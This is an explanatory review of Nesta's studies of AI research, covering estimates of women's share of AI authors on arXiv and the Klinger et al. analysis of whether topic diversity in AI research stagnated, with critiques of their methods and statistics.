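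Like arXlive, the map drew its data from Amazon's cloud, so the developers added dummy data in the same format. The program loads this if it can't reach Amazon, so anyone can start a working map with two commands and then swap in other data. The developers had learned from the code of the Office for National Statistics' census maps and wanted others to benefit in the same way.

They also made it clear that the app is finished and that the team will read bug reports but not merge outside contributions. The repository soon had 16 stars and three copies, and according to myndrws, researchers and other departments were using it as a starting point for their own maps. The release includes only the code that displays the map, so outsiders who want to check how DSIT identified the clusters need its separate methodology report and data download.

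## What did the team find about who does AI research and how varied it is?

In 2019 the team turned from where people did AI research to who did it. Nesta's *Gender Diversity in AI Research*, by Stathoulopoulos, Mateos-Garcia and Hannah Owen, an analyst in Nesta's education team, estimated how many authors of AI papers were women. The team worried that groups made up mostly of men would overlook the harm their systems could do to other people. Earlier counts had covered small, select groups. The company Element AI, for example, had found that women made up 18 per cent of authors at 21 leading conferences. By using arXiv, the team got a much larger sample and could compare AI with other sciences.

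### Counting women among AI authors

The team wanted to find AI papers in every subject on arXiv, including papers that didn't use deep learning. It started with four terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" and "data science". It used a word embedding to find the 250 terms closest to each, and then the 50 closest to each of those. After dropping duplicates and the rarest and most common terms, the team had 2,250 keywords. It labelled a paper as AI if the abstract contained any of them.

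This identified 74,407 AI papers out of almost 1.4 million. The team checked a random sample by hand and estimated precision at 96 per cent. To estimate recall, it assumed that every paper in arXiv's main machine learning category was about AI, and found that the keywords identified 75 per cent of them. Recall may well be lower in subjects such as biology, where researchers who use AI have less reason to mention it in the abstract.

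To infer gender, the team sent authors' full names to Gender API, a commercial service that draws on government records and social networks. The team dropped authors who gave only an initial, results with a stated accuracy below 80 per cent, and papers where fewer than half the authors had a usable result. That left 480,000 of the 772,000 names.

Women were 13.83 per cent of AI authors and 15.51 per cent of authors elsewhere on arXiv. Yet 25.4 per cent of AI papers had at least one woman author, compared with 21.04 per cent of other papers. Larger teams raise this second figure because a paper needs only one woman to count. If women joined teams at random and made up 13.83 per cent of authors, 26 per cent of two-author papers and 36 per cent of three-author papers would include a woman.

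Wang, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Trends in Computer Science Authorship*, found that computer science papers had recently averaged about three authors. They also found that men and women collaborated only about 90 per cent as often as expected by chance, which may help explain why Nesta's figure wasn't higher. Women's share of authors is a better guide to who works in the field, though very long author lists in subjects such as astrophysics may have raised the figure for other sciences.

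Times Higher Education's *Gender equality in AI research going backwards, study finds* (2019) reported that women's share of AI authors had reached 14 per cent in the mid-1990s and again shortly before 2010, then fallen to about 12 per cent. But arXiv had few AI papers in the 1990s, so the earlier peak rests on a small sample. The recent figure is also hard to reconcile with an overall share of 13.83 per cent, because most AI papers are recent. The two figures probably come from different ways of counting authors. It is safer to conclude that women's share had stagnated than that it had fallen.

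Women were 11.3 per cent of Google's AI authors, 11.95 per cent of Microsoft's and 15.66 per cent of IBM's. ETH Zurich's share was lower, at 10.15 per cent, and the University of Washington was the only leading institution above 25 per cent. Mateos-Garcia told Times Higher Education that the data covered too few companies to show whether universities did better.

Nesta also said in its press release that women were more likely to consider social, ethical and political matters in their AI work. The evidence for this was thin. The team compared the wording of papers with and without a woman author, and found significant differences in two subject areas in Britain, Canada and the United States in 2012 and 2015. Its examples, such as "fairness" and "mental", came from British papers.

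Later work on language technology supports the general idea. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked up 750 leading authors and found that women were 34 per cent of those working on fairness, bias and ethics, but 18 per cent of those working on other topics. Women may choose to work on fairness, bias and ethics, or, as Owen suggested in 2019, other people may push them to.

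### What the names could not show

Gender API was less accurate with Chinese names, so the team left China out of its comparison of countries. Better software would only partly solve this. *Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Chinese characters in a name can indicate gender, but spelling the name in Roman letters loses this information. The method also put everyone into one of two genders, so it couldn't count non-binary people.

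The unclassified names could change the estimated share of women. About 38 per cent of names on arXiv could not be reliably assigned a gender. If the same were true of AI authors, and 20 per cent of the unclassified authors were women, women would make up about 16 per cent of all AI authors. Wang and colleagues used the same service without a cut-off, counting an author called Taylor as 0.55 of a woman and 0.45 of a man. This keeps more people in the data but can't determine an author's gender when the name doesn't indicate it.

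More recent studies give higher percentages, partly because they count different people. Ding and colleagues studied 78,000 AI researchers with at least 100 citations each. They could identify the gender of about half, of whom 17.99 per cent were women. The share of women ranged from 13 per cent in robotics to 27 per cent in language research. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) reports that women were the first authors of 23.2 per cent of 15,337 papers from three language research conferences.

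The University of Manchester's *The AI Thesis Network* (2025) describes a widening gender gap in British doctoral theses on AI between 2000 and 2020, but if the gap is in the number of theses, it would widen as the field grew even if women's share stayed the same. Stanford HAI found that the ratio of men to women among AI authors and inventors stayed flat in almost every country from 2010 to 2025, although its data also exclude China. These results support Nesta's finding of stagnation, though its exact percentage is uncertain.

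### Why the team worried about narrowing

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, first released in 2020 and revised in 2022, Klinger and colleagues asked whether AI researchers were settling on deep learning too early. They compared this to the car industry, where the petrol engine beat steam and electric designs and was hard to replace by the time its environmental damage became clear. Deep learning needs a lot of data and computing power, and its decisions are hard to explain, which matters more in medicine than in advertising.

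Deep learning was itself once a neglected alternative. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s, but they could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when they had more data and could use graphics chips developed for video games. Researchers and companies that keep working on an unfashionable method spend their own time and money on something that will benefit everyone if it succeeds, so they may do too little of this work.

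### Finding the papers and their topics

The team downloaded 1.84 million arXiv papers, posted up to August 2020. It began with four categories that were clearly about AI: artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, and the machine learning categories of computer science and statistics. Together they held just under 89,000 papers.

To find AI papers elsewhere, the team took the 20 terms most typical of each category and added similar terms from a word embedding. It counted these terms in the abstracts of other papers and accepted any paper with more than k of them:

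k = (mean outside the category + F × standard deviation outside + mean inside) ÷ 2

Abstracts in the statistics category contained an average of 1.4 of these terms, compared with 0.1 elsewhere. If the standard deviation outside the category were 0.5 and F were 1, k would be 1, so a paper with two of the terms would qualify. The team set F to 2 for the artificial intelligence category because its typical terms included general words such as "agent" and "decision", and a lower value had let in economics papers.

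The team matched papers to institutions as it had in 2018, but this time it included multinational companies. It needed to know only that Google had contributed to a paper, not which office. MAG listed DeepMind's papers under Google, and GRID had no entry for OpenAI, so the team collected lists of papers from both laboratories' websites.

It then sorted the papers with a topic model called topSBM, which links words through the abstracts they share and groups words with similar patterns of links. In 2018 the researchers had settled on 28 topics for CorEx, but topSBM sets the number automatically by searching for the shortest complete description of the network. Splitting a topic in two can shorten the description of the links, but the extra topic must also be described, so the algorithm makes the split only if the total description gets shorter.

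topSBM found 750 topics. The team discarded those that were too general or too hard to interpret, which left just over 550. One covered advertising, clicks and revenue, and another covered law and ethics.

### Three ways to measure diversity

Balance measures how evenly research is spread over the topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares of research, and the total is high when a few topics dominate. The economist Martin Weitzman's measure adds up the distances between topics, regardless of how much research there is on each. Two topics are close if they often occur in the same papers. The Rao-Stirling measure multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

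Suppose a field has only two topics. Image recognition is at a distance of 0.2 from image generation and 0.8 from logic.

| The field's papers | Sum of squared shares | Weitzman | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half image recognition, half image generation | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 |
| Half image recognition, half logic | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20 |
| 90% image recognition, 10% logic | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.07 |

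With only two topics, Weitzman's measure is the distance between them. It is the same for the second and third fields, although almost none of the third is about logic. Rao-Stirling is almost two thirds lower for the third field than for the second.

### Diversity rose, then levelled off

The balance and Rao-Stirling measures of diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, while Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. The paper's title suggests that AI research is narrowing, which is a stronger claim than stagnation. Klinger and colleagues wrote only that diversity had stagnated and had "perhaps even started to decline". They plotted each measure relative to its own average, so their charts show when diversity changed but not whether the change was large.

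The team ran three checks, each with 20 repetitions. It used citations to widen its definition of AI, replaced topSBM with an older topic model, and drew 1,000 papers for each year from 2010 to 2020. The last check matters most because 60 per cent of the AI papers were published after 2018, so recent subjects could have dominated the topics. The pattern was broadly the same each time, except in some versions of Weitzman's measure.

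The team acknowledged that these findings describe shares of research rather than amounts. If the number of logic papers doubles while the number of deep learning papers grows tenfold, the field may look narrower even though more people are working on logic. The team also accepted that some diversity may be "dysfunctional", because academics may keep using an older method out of habit, or because they lack the skills or computers for a better one. The study can't distinguish these academics from researchers who are keeping a promising alternative alive.

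### Was company research narrower?

The team compared 30 random samples of 1,000 papers with company authors to 30 samples of 1,000 papers without, all from after 2015. It kept the samples the same size because a larger collection tends to cover more topics. Company research was less diverse by every measure the team used. Companies favoured advertising, recommendation systems and computer hardware, while academics did relatively more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

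This is good evidence that company research as a whole was narrower, but not that a typical company's research was narrower than a typical university's. A few large companies probably wrote many of the company papers, whereas the other sample came from many universities, each with its own interests.

To compare individual organisations, the team took the 188 with at least 75 AI papers and measured their diversity in 2018, 2019 and 2020. It ran 18 regressions, which adjusted for the year and the number of papers. The published table uses stars to mark the company effect as statistically significant in all of them, but the stars don't match the t-values. One starred effect has a t-value of −0.15. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and it usually has to be above about 2 or below about −2 to count as clear evidence.

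Only five of the 18 models pass this test. All five show companies as less diverse, but they all use the third of the team's three ways of calculating each measure, so the result depends heavily on the choice of method.

Three of the five models have a further problem because they include organisation fixed effects. These give every organisation its own baseline, so the estimates depend only on changes within an organisation. Google was a company in all three years, so its status never changed, and the model can't separate the effect of being a company from the baselines of individual companies. Software may still print a coefficient, for example by dropping one organisation, but it doesn't measure the difference between companies and universities.

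That leaves nine models without fixed effects, and two of them show a clear company effect. Eight of the nine estimates are negative, so companies' research may be somewhat narrower, but the evidence is weak. Klinger and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the effect became stronger and more significant with fixed effects. They also found that MIT, Stanford and other leading American universities were among the narrowest organisations, though these estimates have wide margins of error.

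### How much influence did companies have?

Papers with company authors averaged 26.5 citations, against 13.6 for the rest. The medians were 1 and 0, so a minority of papers received most of the citations in both groups. The team used a Poisson regression, a model for counts, to adjust for year, collaboration and topic. It estimated a company coefficient of about 0.76, which means company papers received about 2.1 times (e^0.76) as many citations as otherwise similar papers.

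Some of this advantage may come from the companies' university partners. About 60 per cent of company papers also had a university author, and the universities that worked most with companies were also highly cited. Citations also don't show that companies changed what other people studied. The team suggested following researchers who start to work with companies, to see whether their topics become narrower.

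### Topics and company publishing since 2022

Stanford HAI found that AI research in 2024 was still concentrated in a few core topics, though it was becoming broader. Machine learning accounted for 37 per cent of the topic labels and computer vision for 22.4 per cent, while work on generative AI grew sharply. These figures can't be used to test the team's finding, because they are based on about ten broad labels rather than the team's 550 topics. For example, researchers could all move to the same kind of language model without changing the share labelled "machine learning".

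Industry produced 11.5 per cent of AI publications in 2024, and academia 68.1 per cent. The number of industry papers among the 100 most cited fell to six that year, but Stanford HAI counts collaborations between companies and universities separately. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100. Large companies were still publishing influential research, often with academics.

Companies were much less open about their leading models. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's data for 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four had open-source training code. Klinger and colleagues had recognised that companies kept some results private. They expected this missing work to be mostly applied, and thought that including it would have made the research look less diverse. That was a reasonable guess in 2022, but companies now also withhold basic information about how they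 train their most advanced systems. Repeating the study today would show which topics companies publish on, which may differ considerably from what they work on.
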